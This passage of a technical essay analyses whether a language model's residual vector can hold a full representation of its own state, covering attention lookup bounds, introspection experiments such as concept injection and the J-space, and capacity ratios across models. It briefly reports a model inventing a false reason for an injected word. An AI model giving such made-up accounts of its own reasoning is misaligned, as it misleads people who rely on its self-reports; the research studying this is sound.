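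The items in the last three rows of the table can't reach later positions through attention, because layer 32 computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, and no later attention block reads what the layer then adds. From these last steps, later positions receive only the token that the software picks. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the software picks "yes", the next position receives the same token as it would have if "yes" had been certain. Information about how close the choice was is available there only if an earlier layer had already computed something similar.

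Within a prompt, later positions don't even receive a token chosen by the model, because the user has already supplied the next one. The software could therefore skip layer 32's queries, attention weights, MLP activations and final vectors at every prompt position except the last without changing the reply. Under a strict reading of the lookup standard, the full state doesn't qualify, because later positions can never reach part of it.

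A program that simulates a transformer from outside can recompute any result it hasn't stored. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) describes a program that works out any layer's results by recomputing the layer below as often as necessary. Its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of layers. The transformer itself can't do this within one pass, because each of its layers runs only once.

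### How much one attention layer can deliver

Even for the parts of the state that are readable, there is a limit to what one layer can fetch. Peng and colleagues study questions that combine two facts. A prompt lists the mother of each person and the profession of each mother, then asks for the profession of John's mother. If g(x) is the mother of x and f(y) is the profession of y, the answer is f(g(x)). They prove that a single attention layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

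H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

In this formula, H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers one head outputs (not the width of the stream), p is the number of bits per number, and n is the number of entries in each list (not the context length).

The proof uses three imaginary people who divide the prompt between them. Faye knows the list f, Grace knows the list g, and Xavier knows the name x in the question. Xavier has to work out the answer. Faye and Grace can each send him one message, but can't talk to each other.

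There are nⁿ possible lists f, so Faye needs n log₂ n bits to tell Xavier which one she has. With four entries, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible lists, and a full description takes 8 bits. If Faye can send only 7 bits, she has 128 possible messages, so at least two lists must share a message. Those lists differ in at least one entry, and if Grace's list points to that entry, Xavier can't know the answer, even if Grace has told him everything she knows.

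The three people could use an attention layer to compute their messages. The output of a head at Xavier's position is a fraction:

(sum of weight × value over all tokens) / (sum of weights over all tokens)

Here the weights are the exponentials of the scores, before the softmax divides them by their total. The numerator and denominator each split into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's. For each head, Faye only has to send her part of the numerator, which is d numbers, and her part of the denominator, which is one number. Her message is therefore H(d + 1)p bits long. If the layer always gave the right answer, Xavier could always work out that answer from this message. By the pigeonhole principle, he can't always do this when the message is shorter than n log₂ n bits.

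For a layer the size of Llama 3.1 8B's, with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, H(d + 1)p is 66,048 bits. This is the nominal capacity of one residual vector plus 512 bits for the 32 denominators. One layer can therefore deliver about one vector's worth of information to a position, however much the cache contains. The theorem guarantees errors once each list has more than about 5,300 entries. At 10,000 entries, the layer would answer at least about 17% of questions wrongly, averaged over random lists. (Hardware that keeps 32 bits while adding would raise the threshold to about 9,900.)

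The real limit is probably lower, because the bound allows Faye to encode her list in the best possible way, whereas an attention head can only send sums. Peng and colleagues describe these sums as a very poor way to encode a list when someone has to be able to recover any entry from it.

A head can copy from any position, but it can look up an entry in a list only if the reading position already has the information that identifies the entry. If the query contains the mother's name, a head can put all its weight on the matching entry, and the length of the list hardly matters. In the composition problem, the query contains only John's name. Faye can't tell from her tokens which entry is relevant, so her message has to cover all of them.

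### The induction task

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a similar limit for a simpler problem. At each position, the model has to find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. After "A B C A", for example, the answer is "B". Language models commonly learn attention heads that do this, called induction heads.

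The result is that a one-layer transformer needs

hmp = Ω(n)

where h is the number of heads, m is the embedding dimension, p is the number of bits per number and n is the length of the input. The Ω means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to n. The theorem doesn't give a specific length at which Llama's layers would fail, because it leaves the constant of proportionality open.

The proof again divides the input between people who exchange messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has the number of the entry he wants. Only Alice can send a message. She doesn't know which entry Bob wants, so she has to send at least k bits. To turn this into an induction task, they interleave their symbols. Before each of Alice's bits, Bob writes a question mark if it is the one he wants and a 0 otherwise, and they finish with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 0 and Bob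 wants the third, the sequence is

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?

The previous question mark is followed by 1, so the answer is 1. In a one-layer transformer, the final position can find the earlier question mark, but the value stored there depends only on that token and its position, not on the token that follows. Alice's contribution to each head is again a small set of sums, and her contributions to all the heads together take a number of bits proportional to hmp. That number must be at least k, which is about half of n.

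### Why the argument fails with two layers

A two-layer transformer can solve the induction task with a constant number of heads, constant width and O(log n) bits per number. In the first layer, each position copies the token before it. In the second, the final question mark attends to a position whose copied token is a question mark and retrieves that position's own token. In the sequence above, that token is the 1 after the earlier question mark.

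The proof fails because the first layer mixes Alice's and Bob's information. After that layer, the vectors at Alice's positions also contain Bob's symbols, so she can't compute her part of the second layer's sums from her bits alone. She needs Bob's choice first, and then she has to send only one bit.

The same applies to the professions. If each entry of the two lists occupies one position, the first layer can fetch the name of John's mother and add it to the stream at John's position. The second layer's query then contains her name. In the communication version of the problem, Xavier asks Faye for one entry, and her answer takes log₂ n bits, or about 12.4 bits for a list of 5,300. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't extend to several layers, although they suspect that multi-layer models have the same weakness. They also give anecdotal examples of language models failing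 on much shorter lists, but those models had many layers, so the theorem can't explain the failures.

Longer chains of lookups need more layers. Sanford and colleagues cite their earlier finding that repeating the induction step k times requires a number of layers that grows with log k, unless the model is very large. That result depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computation.

Many questions about a model's own state are chains of this type. To answer "What was stored at the position that this head attended to most?", the model has to find the position before it can read what was stored there. If the head is in layer 20, its output isn't available at later positions until layer 21, and every further step takes another layer. A 32-layer model has enough layers for a short chain but not for an arbitrarily long one.

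Total bandwidth is less of an obstacle. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 32 heads can deliver 128 numbers each to a new position, or 4,096 in total, while each earlier position stores 1,024 values. Four heads share each set of values, so if they attend to four different positions, one new position can read all the values of four earlier ones. Reading every value in a context of 131,072 tokens would then take at least 32,768 new positions. These positions also add values of their own, and reading would outpace them only if every head copied perfectly and attended to exactly the right position, which ordinary training does not reward.

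### Writing the state out as text

Generated text is the only path from the last layer back to the first. The chosen token enters the next position as an embedding and passes through all 32 layers, so a model can continue a computation that it can't finish in one pass. For example, it can write that Turing was born in London and then look up which country London is in. As Peng and colleagues point out, even a single-layer transformer could solve the composition problem this way, because the intermediate answer is short enough to write down.

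They also prove a lower bound on the number of steps this takes when a one-layer model has to apply a function many times in succession. The number grows at least in proportion to √(n / Hdp). For a layer of Llama's size, Hdp is 65,536, so the square root is only about 1.4 even for a list with 131,072 entries. The bound therefore doesn't limit such a model in practice.

Text is a poor way to copy activations, however. A token carries at most 17 bits, while the residual vectors and MLP activations at one position come to 593,920 numbers, or 9.5 million bits. Writing them out would take at least

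9,502,720 / 16.97 ≈ 560,000 tokens

This is more than four times the maximum context, even if the model uses every token in its vocabulary equally often, which would produce gibberish. At the 3.05 bits per token of likely text, the copy would take about 3.1 million tokens. If the model wrote each number as an ordinary decimal of four tokens, the copy would take about 2.4 million.

The copy could never catch up with the model's state. Each token the model writes adds a position with another 593,920 residual and MLP numbers. Describing one position therefore creates 560,000 new positions to describe, so the copy would fall further behind even with a larger context window.

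An identifying code in text is much shorter. If the model repeats a 1,000-token prompt word for word, anyone with the weights can use that text to recompute the state the prompt produced. But the model needs only the prompt's words to repeat it, so a perfect repetition is no evidence that the model can report anything about its neurons or attention patterns.

Written text works best for small results the model has already extracted. One token has enough possible values to identify almost any position in a full context, or to record the answer to a single lookup. To write such a fact about its own state, a model must get it into the final vector at some position, in a form the unembedding can turn into the right token.

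## Comparing the count with what models report about themselves

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites two cases from earlier research at Anthropic as evidence that models can report some of their computations but not others. Both involve Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When a user asks it to add 36 and 59, it answers correctly, but the steps it describes don't match the several mechanisms that contribute to the sum, including one that responds to totals near 92. For 5 × √0.64, rounded down, it describes its steps accurately.

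Lack of room is a poor explanation for the difference. A correct account of either calculation would fit into 30 tokens, or about 500 bits, and experimenters have stored nearly ten times as much in one vector of Llama 3.1 8B. Models often fail to report even a single fact about themselves. If width were the main limit on self-knowledge, we would expect them to report small facts reliably and fail only as the reports grew.

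### Learning to report one direction

Li and colleagues adapted a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people watch a live score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. They scored each sentence by averaging the model's residual stream vectors for it at one layer and taking the dot product of that average with a chosen direction. Sentences that scored above the median got the label 1, and the rest got 0. They then gave the model a series of labelled sentences and had it predict the label of a new one. They told the model in the prompt that the label reflected its own activation, but did not describe the direction.

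The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 7 billion. The sentences were 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. Li and colleagues used half to find directions and the other half for the tests. One direction was the best at separating moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. Principal components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the vectors vary along them.

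Llama 3.1 8B reported the labels more accurately as the number of examples grew. It learned the morality direction fastest and did worse on the components, especially the later ones. A linear classifier with direct access to the activations did much better than the model on the same labels. The activations therefore contained the answers in an easily readable form, and the model failed to report many of them. (The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which also had to infer from the examples which direction the labels referred to.)

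In a second task, the model had to produce activations that would earn a given label. It could do this to some extent when it wrote its own sentence, but much less when the experimenters supplied the sentence and it could change only its internal response. For components 1 to 32, a prompt aimed at one component moved that component more than the average component. For components 128 and 512, the prompt moved the targeted component less than the average. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions the model can control span somewhere between 32 and 128 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for the whole stream. They describe the reportable space as similarly small but give no figure.

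The estimate for control is also rough. The components came from 600 sentences, and 600 vectors can vary around their average in at most 599 directions, so the experiment did not test the other 3,497. Chance differences between the sampled sentences also strongly influence late components such as the 512th, so it would be surprising if a model could control those precisely.

A more basic doubt is whether the task requires self-monitoring at all. The tokens determine the activations, so every label is also a function of the sentence. A model could learn that sentences about stealing get a 0 without monitoring its own activations, and so could a different model or a person. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic raises this objection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He adds that a model told to imitate a label might shift its activations simply because it is preparing to write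 similar text. Li and colleagues argue that their method lets researchers specify exactly which internal quantity a model has to report. They don't claim to have found an ability beyond ordinary learning from examples.

### Reporting something that the text does not contain

Lindsey's own experiments avoid the problem by adding information to the activations that the tokens don't contain. For each of 50 words, he recorded the residual vector at one layer just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word. He then subtracted the average vector for 100 other words to get a concept vector. He added this vector to the residual stream at the same layer while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The prompt explained the procedure and said that half the trials would contain an injection.

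A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it named the word. Otherwise, the model could have started writing about bread and inferred from its own text that someone had injected "bread". Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. With 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%. Picking the best combination after seeing the results also tends to inflate the figure. Without an injection, the publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

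Lindsey checked whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes. He injected them during unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model did not say yes more often. He also tried a prompt that let the model name any concept when it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors were less effective, and the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much higher strength.

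The result depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model appeared to be aware of the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

Identifying one of 50 words takes 5.6 bits, and identifying any token in a vocabulary the size of Llama's takes 17. Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at every position from just before the question onwards, yet the best models failed to report the concept about four times in five. The width of the stream can't explain failures to report so little information. The failures may be partly due to the artificial setup, because training doesn't include injected vectors and a vector may not represent what the experimenter intends.

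### Checking an answer against an earlier intention

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests whether a model can consult its earlier activations. The experimenter shows the model a sentence, asks which word comes to mind, and fills in an unrelated answer for the model, such as "bread". When the experimenter then asks whether that answer was intentional or an accident, models usually reply that it was an accident.

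Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the concept vector for "bread" added at the positions of the original sentence. The model accepted the word as intentional much more often, and sometimes invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread. Injecting the vector during the follow-up question had no similar effect, so the model seems to compare the word in its reply with what it was representing before the reply.

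Here a later position looks up an earlier internal state through attention. The lookup retrieves something quite specific, but the model can combine it with a false explanation, as the invented reason shows. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, while the detection experiment worked best two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey therefore suspects that models have several narrow mechanisms for introspection, possibly borrowed from other tasks, and says his experiments provide no evidence of a general one.

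### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for everything a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method starts from a residual vector h at layer ℓ. A small change to any of its d numbers slightly changes the numbers in the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. A d × d table called the Jacobian records how strongly each number affects each of the others. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ, and used it to convert h into a score for every token:

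lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation step. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It assigns each vocabulary token one direction in the stream, called the token's J-lens vector. An older method, the logit lens, is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so it reads middle-layer vectors as if they came from the final layer.

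Averaging over contexts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects that depend on the context. Suppose one direction always raises the score of "soccer" by 2, while another raises it by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest. Their averages are 2 and 0, so only the first contributes to the J-lens vector for "soccer".

There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of J-lens vectors could produce almost any vector in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. The J-space is small because only a few of its directions are active at once, although all of its directions together span most of the stream.

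The J-lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

Researchers estimated how many J-lens vectors are active by adding them one at a time to an approximation of the residual vector, until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. The median count was about 25 from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network, and close to zero in the first third. At the layers they tested, the active vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions would.

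Twenty-five active vectors amount to fewer than 25 separate ideas. In another experiment, the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-lens readout contained only about six of the words already read at a time across all the layers in this range, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared in the readout after a few items, including words the model had not yet read. The J-space was representing the category, and many J-lens vectors contributed to it.

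### What depends on the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this small part of the activations makes a concept reportable. They split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a J-space part, with a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder with about 93%. The model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Swapping the J-space part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, although they scaled both changes to the same size. That 5% fell to zero when they also prevented later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space.

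Some of this is true by construction, because the J-lens vectors were chosen for their effect on output words. But that doesn't explain why the J-space also matters for reasoning that the model never puts into words. On 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the spider question, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept redirected the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder redirected it 28% of the time, or 6% with the J-space held fixed.

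They also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, so that the test would not simply block its answers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero at the strongest setting. The model also did much worse on analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets. Its performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

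Suppressing the J-space also made the model describe its own experience in a flatter, more mechanical way. But its descriptions of another person's experience changed in the same way, so this is not evidence of a mechanism specific to self-description.

### Outside assessments and a negative result on GPT-2

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the J-space paper, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) did so in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once, and we are conscious of whatever has entered this shared workspace.

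Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space resembles such a workspace in important ways, but they question the figure of 25 concepts. Most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items. They suspect that counting output tokens inflates the total, because several tokens can describe one object or scene, and they consider the J-space closer to a single state of mind. Gurnee and colleagues added the list experiment after an early draft of Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, and its results support the lower estimate. In another added experiment, the model could hold two concepts at once but had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while holding one. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of limited capacity, though they say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

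Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also contributed to the commentary. He independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which matters because outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations.

The J-lens does poorly on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The logit lens ranks the model's most likely next token higher than the J-lens does at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and the two are nearly tied at the remaining layer. The J-lens also does worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is closer to its purpose. The test averages the Jacobian over only 30 text sequences, but using 150 doesn't change the outcome for GPT-2 small.

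The GPT-2 test is a reason not to assume that the J-lens works on every transformer, but it is weaker evidence against the J-space itself. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and a ranking test gives a lens a higher score for predicting the output even when the aim is to find intermediate concepts that the model doesn't output. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly in most of Claude's layers. The GPT-2 test doesn't exchange or remove J-lens vectors, so it can't show whether GPT-2 has representations with the same role.

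Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. The J-lens can only name concepts that have a single token, so it shows "prompt" and "injection" separately for a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in text that the model reads). It lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other. Some readouts make no sense to humans. The method may also miss reportable content in early layers, so the J-space could be only part of what a model can report.

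### Why a share of variance is not a share of information

The 10% figure refers to variance, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Information depends on how many different states one can tell apart, so the figure does not show that models can report at most a tenth of the information in their activations.

Suppose a vector contains two independent numbers. The first is either −10 or 10, with equal probability, so it carries one bit and has a variance of 100. The second takes one of 16 equally likely values between −1.5 and 1.5, spaced 0.2 apart, so it carries four bits but has a variance of only 0.85. The second number accounts for 80% of the information but less than 1% of the total variance.

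Noise changes the calculation but doesn't make the two shares equal. For a normally distributed signal well above the noise, reducing the variance to a tenth removes ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.7 bits, per direction. A direction that carried eight bits would still carry more than six.

If Claude's vocabulary were the same size as Llama's, describing the contents of the J-space would take roughly 740 bits. Choosing 25 active tokens would take about 340, and recording the strength of each at 16 bits would add 400. The total is about 1% of the nominal capacity of a Llama 3.1 8B vector and 15% of its measured capacity. The comparison is only illustrative because Anthropic has not published Claude's width, and some of the 740 bits would be redundant when the active tokens describe the same idea. Choosing six unrelated words would take about 92 bits.

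The percentage of variance also doesn't measure how useful the rest of the activations are. Much of the remainder tracks grammar and other low-level details that a model needs to write fluent text but rarely has to discuss.

### Why low access does not show that the vector is full

A model may fail to report something because its residual vector has no room for it, because nothing in the network moves the information to where it could be used in a report, or because the model was never trained to answer that kind of question. The clearest way to distinguish these explanations is to change what a model can report while keeping its width the same.

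Gurnee and colleagues studied passages with a fixed line length. When Claude continues such a passage, it breaks the lines at about the right place, so it must be tracking the number of characters, but no numbers appear in the J-lens readout. When Claude is asked how long a line is, numbers appear at 20 positions in one example, and it answers 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changes the answer to 65, but doesn't change where Claude breaks lines. The vector had room for the count in both cases, but the count was missing from the J-space in the first because the task didn't require it there.

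The model's reports also depend on how information is routed between positions. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that most strongly copy J-space content from one position to another. Switching these heads off reduced the rate at which the model named an injected concept from 54% to 9%, without changing the width of the residual stream. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate.

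Training after pretraining also affects how well models detect injected concepts. Lindsey tested variants of several Claude models that shared the same pretrained network, and therefore the same width, but had different later training to make them less likely to refuse requests. Some were better at detecting injected concepts, and some gave many more false alarms. The purely pretrained models he tried detected injected concepts no more often than they gave false alarms.

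Width may still matter, because many concepts are harder to read at once than to store. Under Garg and colleagues' rule for dot products, reading k active features out of m possible ones requires a width proportional to k² log m. Ignoring the unknown constant, a width of 4,096 and 128,256 possible tokens give k ≈ 19, which is close to the 25 active vectors in the J-space. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the constant could change the result considerably, the formula covers the worst case, and Claude's width is unknown. But a limit on how many concepts a model can easily read at once could apply long before the vector runs out of bits to store them.

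To show that such a limit had been reached, an experiment would have to increase the number of things a model must report until its accuracy falls, and then show that this number changes with width. The list experiment does part of this, because the number of unrelated words in the J-space levels off at about six. But the model can retrieve earlier words through attention, so there is little need to keep them all in the current vector. Gurnee and colleagues also didn't compare models of different widths on this task.

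### Whether larger models report more

There is some evidence that self-report improves with model size, but it is weak. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in most of Lindsey's experiments and were the most capable of the nine released models he tested. Among the other seven, detection of injected concepts did not closely follow capability. Opus 4 and 4.1 are closely related, so they hardly count as two independent examples, and Lindsey notes that Claude models differ in many ways besides capability. He finished these experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5.

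Gurnee and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 named injected concepts at a higher rate than Lindsey's 20%, but they began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so it only had to identify the concept. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 is better at introspection. They also found that larger models are generally better at keeping a concept in mind on request while copying an unrelated sentence. They don't know how the J-space changes with size, or whether small models have one.

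Among the Llama and Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested, larger ones generally had stronger control over the morality direction, but Llama models did better than Qwen models of similar size. These results concern control, and a model might become better at changing its activations without becoming better at describing them.

Li and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 70B are the closest thing to a direct test of width. Its residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, twice as many as the 8B model's, but the estimate of its controllable space is the same, between 32 and 128 dimensions. If width set the limit, we might expect the number to double, but they tested no components between the 32nd and the 128th, so they would have missed an increase from 50 to 100. The 70B model also has more layers, so even a clear increase would not have shown that the extra width was responsible.

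## Repeating the count as models grow

Larger language models usually have more layers, a wider residual stream and a longer context. More layers add activations but no information, a wider stream adds room in each vector, and a longer context adds information that the vector would have to hold. Whether a complete self-representation becomes harder to fit in a vector as models grow therefore depends on which of the three grows fastest, and on whether the representation has to be a literal copy or only an identifying code.

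### How depth, width and context enter the comparison

The raw ratio compares the number of activations at one position with the width of the stream. If we count only residual vectors and MLP activations, it is

((L + 1)d + Lm) / d = (L + 1) + Lm/d

Developers usually widen the MLP in proportion to the stream, so m/d changes little and the raw ratio depends almost entirely on depth. With 10 layers and m = 4d, the ratio is 11 + 40 = 51 whether the stream holds 100 numbers or 10,000. Doubling the depth to 20 layers raises it to 21 + 80 = 101.

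The information ratio compares the information content of the full state with the nominal capacity of one vector:

n log₂|V| / (d · b)

This ratio equals the context length divided by the break-even length. It doubles when n doubles, halves when d doubles, and does not depend on L. Vocabulary size has little effect, since increasing it from 50,000 to 250,000 entries adds only 2.3 bits per token.

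The two ratios can move in opposite directions as a model gains weights. Each layer of a GPT-style model has about 12d² weights, from four d × d matrices for attention and two d × 4d matrices for the MLP. If depth and width grow in proportion, the number of weights grows as the cube of either, so a model with a thousand times as many weights is ten times as deep and as wide. Its raw ratio is then about ten times higher, while its information ratio is ten times lower unless the context has also grown.

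### The ratios for six models

Developers have published the dimensions of all six models in the table. The counts assume 16 bits per number and, for the two mixture-of-experts models (DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B), include only the experts that run.

| Model | Layers | Width | MLP activations per layer | Context | Raw ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 1,024 | 241 | 0.62 |
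| GPT-3 (2020) | 96 | 12,288 | 49,152 | 2,048 | 481 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 131,072 | 145 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 131,072 | 537 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 61 | 7,168 | 18,432 | 131,072 | 219 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (2025) | 36 | 2,880 | 11,520 | 131,072 | 181 | 50 |

GPT-3 is twice as deep as GPT-2 XL and 7.7 times as wide, with twice the context. Its raw ratio is twice as high, but its information ratio is only about a quarter as high. Both models have contexts shorter than their break-even lengths, which are about 1,640 tokens for GPT-2 XL and 12,600 for GPT-3. One residual vector in either model therefore has nominal room to identify any text the model can read, even though the models' raw ratios are in the hundreds.

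Longer contexts then reversed the trend. Llama 3.1 405B is only a third wider than GPT-3 but accepts 64 times as many tokens, so its information ratio is 52 times higher. The ratio of the raw count for a whole text to the width of one vector is about 250,000 for GPT-2 XL, 1 million for GPT-3 and 70 million for Llama 3.1 405B. This increase also comes mainly from longer contexts, with very little from depth.

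At a fixed context length, a larger model can have a lower information ratio. The 405B model is four times as wide as the 8B model, so its ratio is a quarter as high, or about 1.5 for likely text at 3.05 bits per token. If the 405B model could predict a text well enough to encode it at 2 bits per token, one of its vectors would have exactly enough nominal capacity for a full context.

A model with more weights can have a narrower stream. GPT-OSS 120B has about 15 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, but its stream is narrower because most of its weights are in its experts. It also has the highest information ratio in the table.

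Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next extends the context further. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, training on texts of 256K tokens, and tests on texts of up to a million tokens. With that vocabulary, a text of 256K (262,144) tokens contains up to 4.7 million bits. A vector storing 16 bits per number would need about 294,000 numbers to hold them, 18 times the width of Llama 3.1 405B.

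This model also gives later positions fewer ways to look up earlier ones, even as the information in the context grows. Three of every four layers compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state instead of storing keys and values for each token, which leaves fewer layers that can retrieve a particular part of the text. The remaining layers use ordinary attention for most of training, but in the final version each position attends to only about 2,048 selected earlier tokens.

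OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the widths and depths of their leading models, so outsiders can't calculate either ratio for them.

### Why deeper models repeat themselves

The raw ratio counts each layer's residual vector as a new set of numbers, although these vectors are running totals. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how much these vectors resemble one another in sixteen open models. They ran 10,000 passages through each model and calculated ρ(k), the average similarity between layers k apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. They define effective depth as

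L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), with the sum running from k = 1 to L − 1

The effective depth equals the number of layers, L, if the layers are completely dissimilar, and 1 if they are all alike. The models with at least 7 billion parameters had between 32 and 64 layers, but their effective depths were 1.15 to 2.30.

Even if every layer added something unrelated to all the others, the running totals would still resemble one another, and the effective depth would be 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. A low value therefore doesn't mean that most layers do nothing. Fifteen of the sixteen models had an effective depth below 2L/(L + 1), which Gahtan and colleagues attribute largely to similarities between what different layers add.

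An approximate copy of the residual vectors could therefore grow more slowly with depth than the raw ratio does. Tomar and colleagues exploited a similar redundancy by storing only the differences between layers. An exact copy might not benefit, because the similarity measure ignores rotation and overall scale, so two layers can score 1 even if every number differs.

### Widening the stream without widening the layers

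Doubling the width of a whole model quadruples the weights in each layer. Several recent designs avoid most of this cost by widening only the residual stream. In hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, each position has w residual vectors instead of one. Each attention block or MLP receives a weighted sum of these vectors, and the model adds the output back to each vector with a separate weight:

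input = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_w x_w
xᵢ′ = (rᵢ₁x₁ + rᵢ₂x₂ + … + rᵢ_w x_w) + cᵢ · block(input)

The weights r mix the vectors with one another. Suppose there are two vectors of one number each, 4 and 2. If the read weights are both ½, the block receives 3. Suppose it then returns 5, with write weights of 1 and 0 and no mixing between the vectors. The first vector becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and the second stays at 2 for later layers.

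Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2025, require the mixing weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1 in every row and column. Each mixing step then only averages the vectors, which keeps their size under control over many layers.

The Qwen Team compared several versions with four vectors per position. The test models had 25 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and were trained on 560 billion tokens.

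| Residual design | Loss | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | 1.617 | 50.91 |
| mHC, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.49 |
| mHC, weights that depend on the token's vectors | 1.594 | 54.47 |
| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.66 |

The Gated Residual, the version in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, doesn't mix the vectors and has a separate read weight for each number in each vector. Most of the reduction in loss came from widening with constant weights, but more than half of the gain on benchmarks came from letting the weights vary.

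Because the four vectors never mix, the team could calculate how much of each block's input came from each earlier block. They did this in a 20-layer model and compared it with an otherwise identical model with one vector. One of the four vectors carried block outputs across many layers, while the other three mostly connected nearby layers. The first layer's token-mixing block supplied 13.8% of the input to attention in layer 15, compared with 2.0% in the one-vector model. The team found exactly one long-range vector in each of five trained models.

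This matters for self-representation because an ordinary stream has to keep copies of earlier results in the same d numbers as everything else. But the strongest connections through the long-range vector all started in the first layer, and connections that skipped 2 to 12 layers became weaker overall. The extra width kept some early results available but did not preserve results evenly across the computation.

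*Virtual Width Networks* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) divides the stream into smaller segments and learns how to combine them. With a stream eight times as wide, a model with 3.3 billion active parameters matched the ordinary model's loss with 2.5 times fewer training tokens. In a smaller model, widening the stream by factors of 2, 4 and 8 lowered the loss by 0.020, 0.028 and 0.035, so the first doubling gave more than half of the reduction. A fitted curve puts the reduction from each later doubling at about 0.0069.

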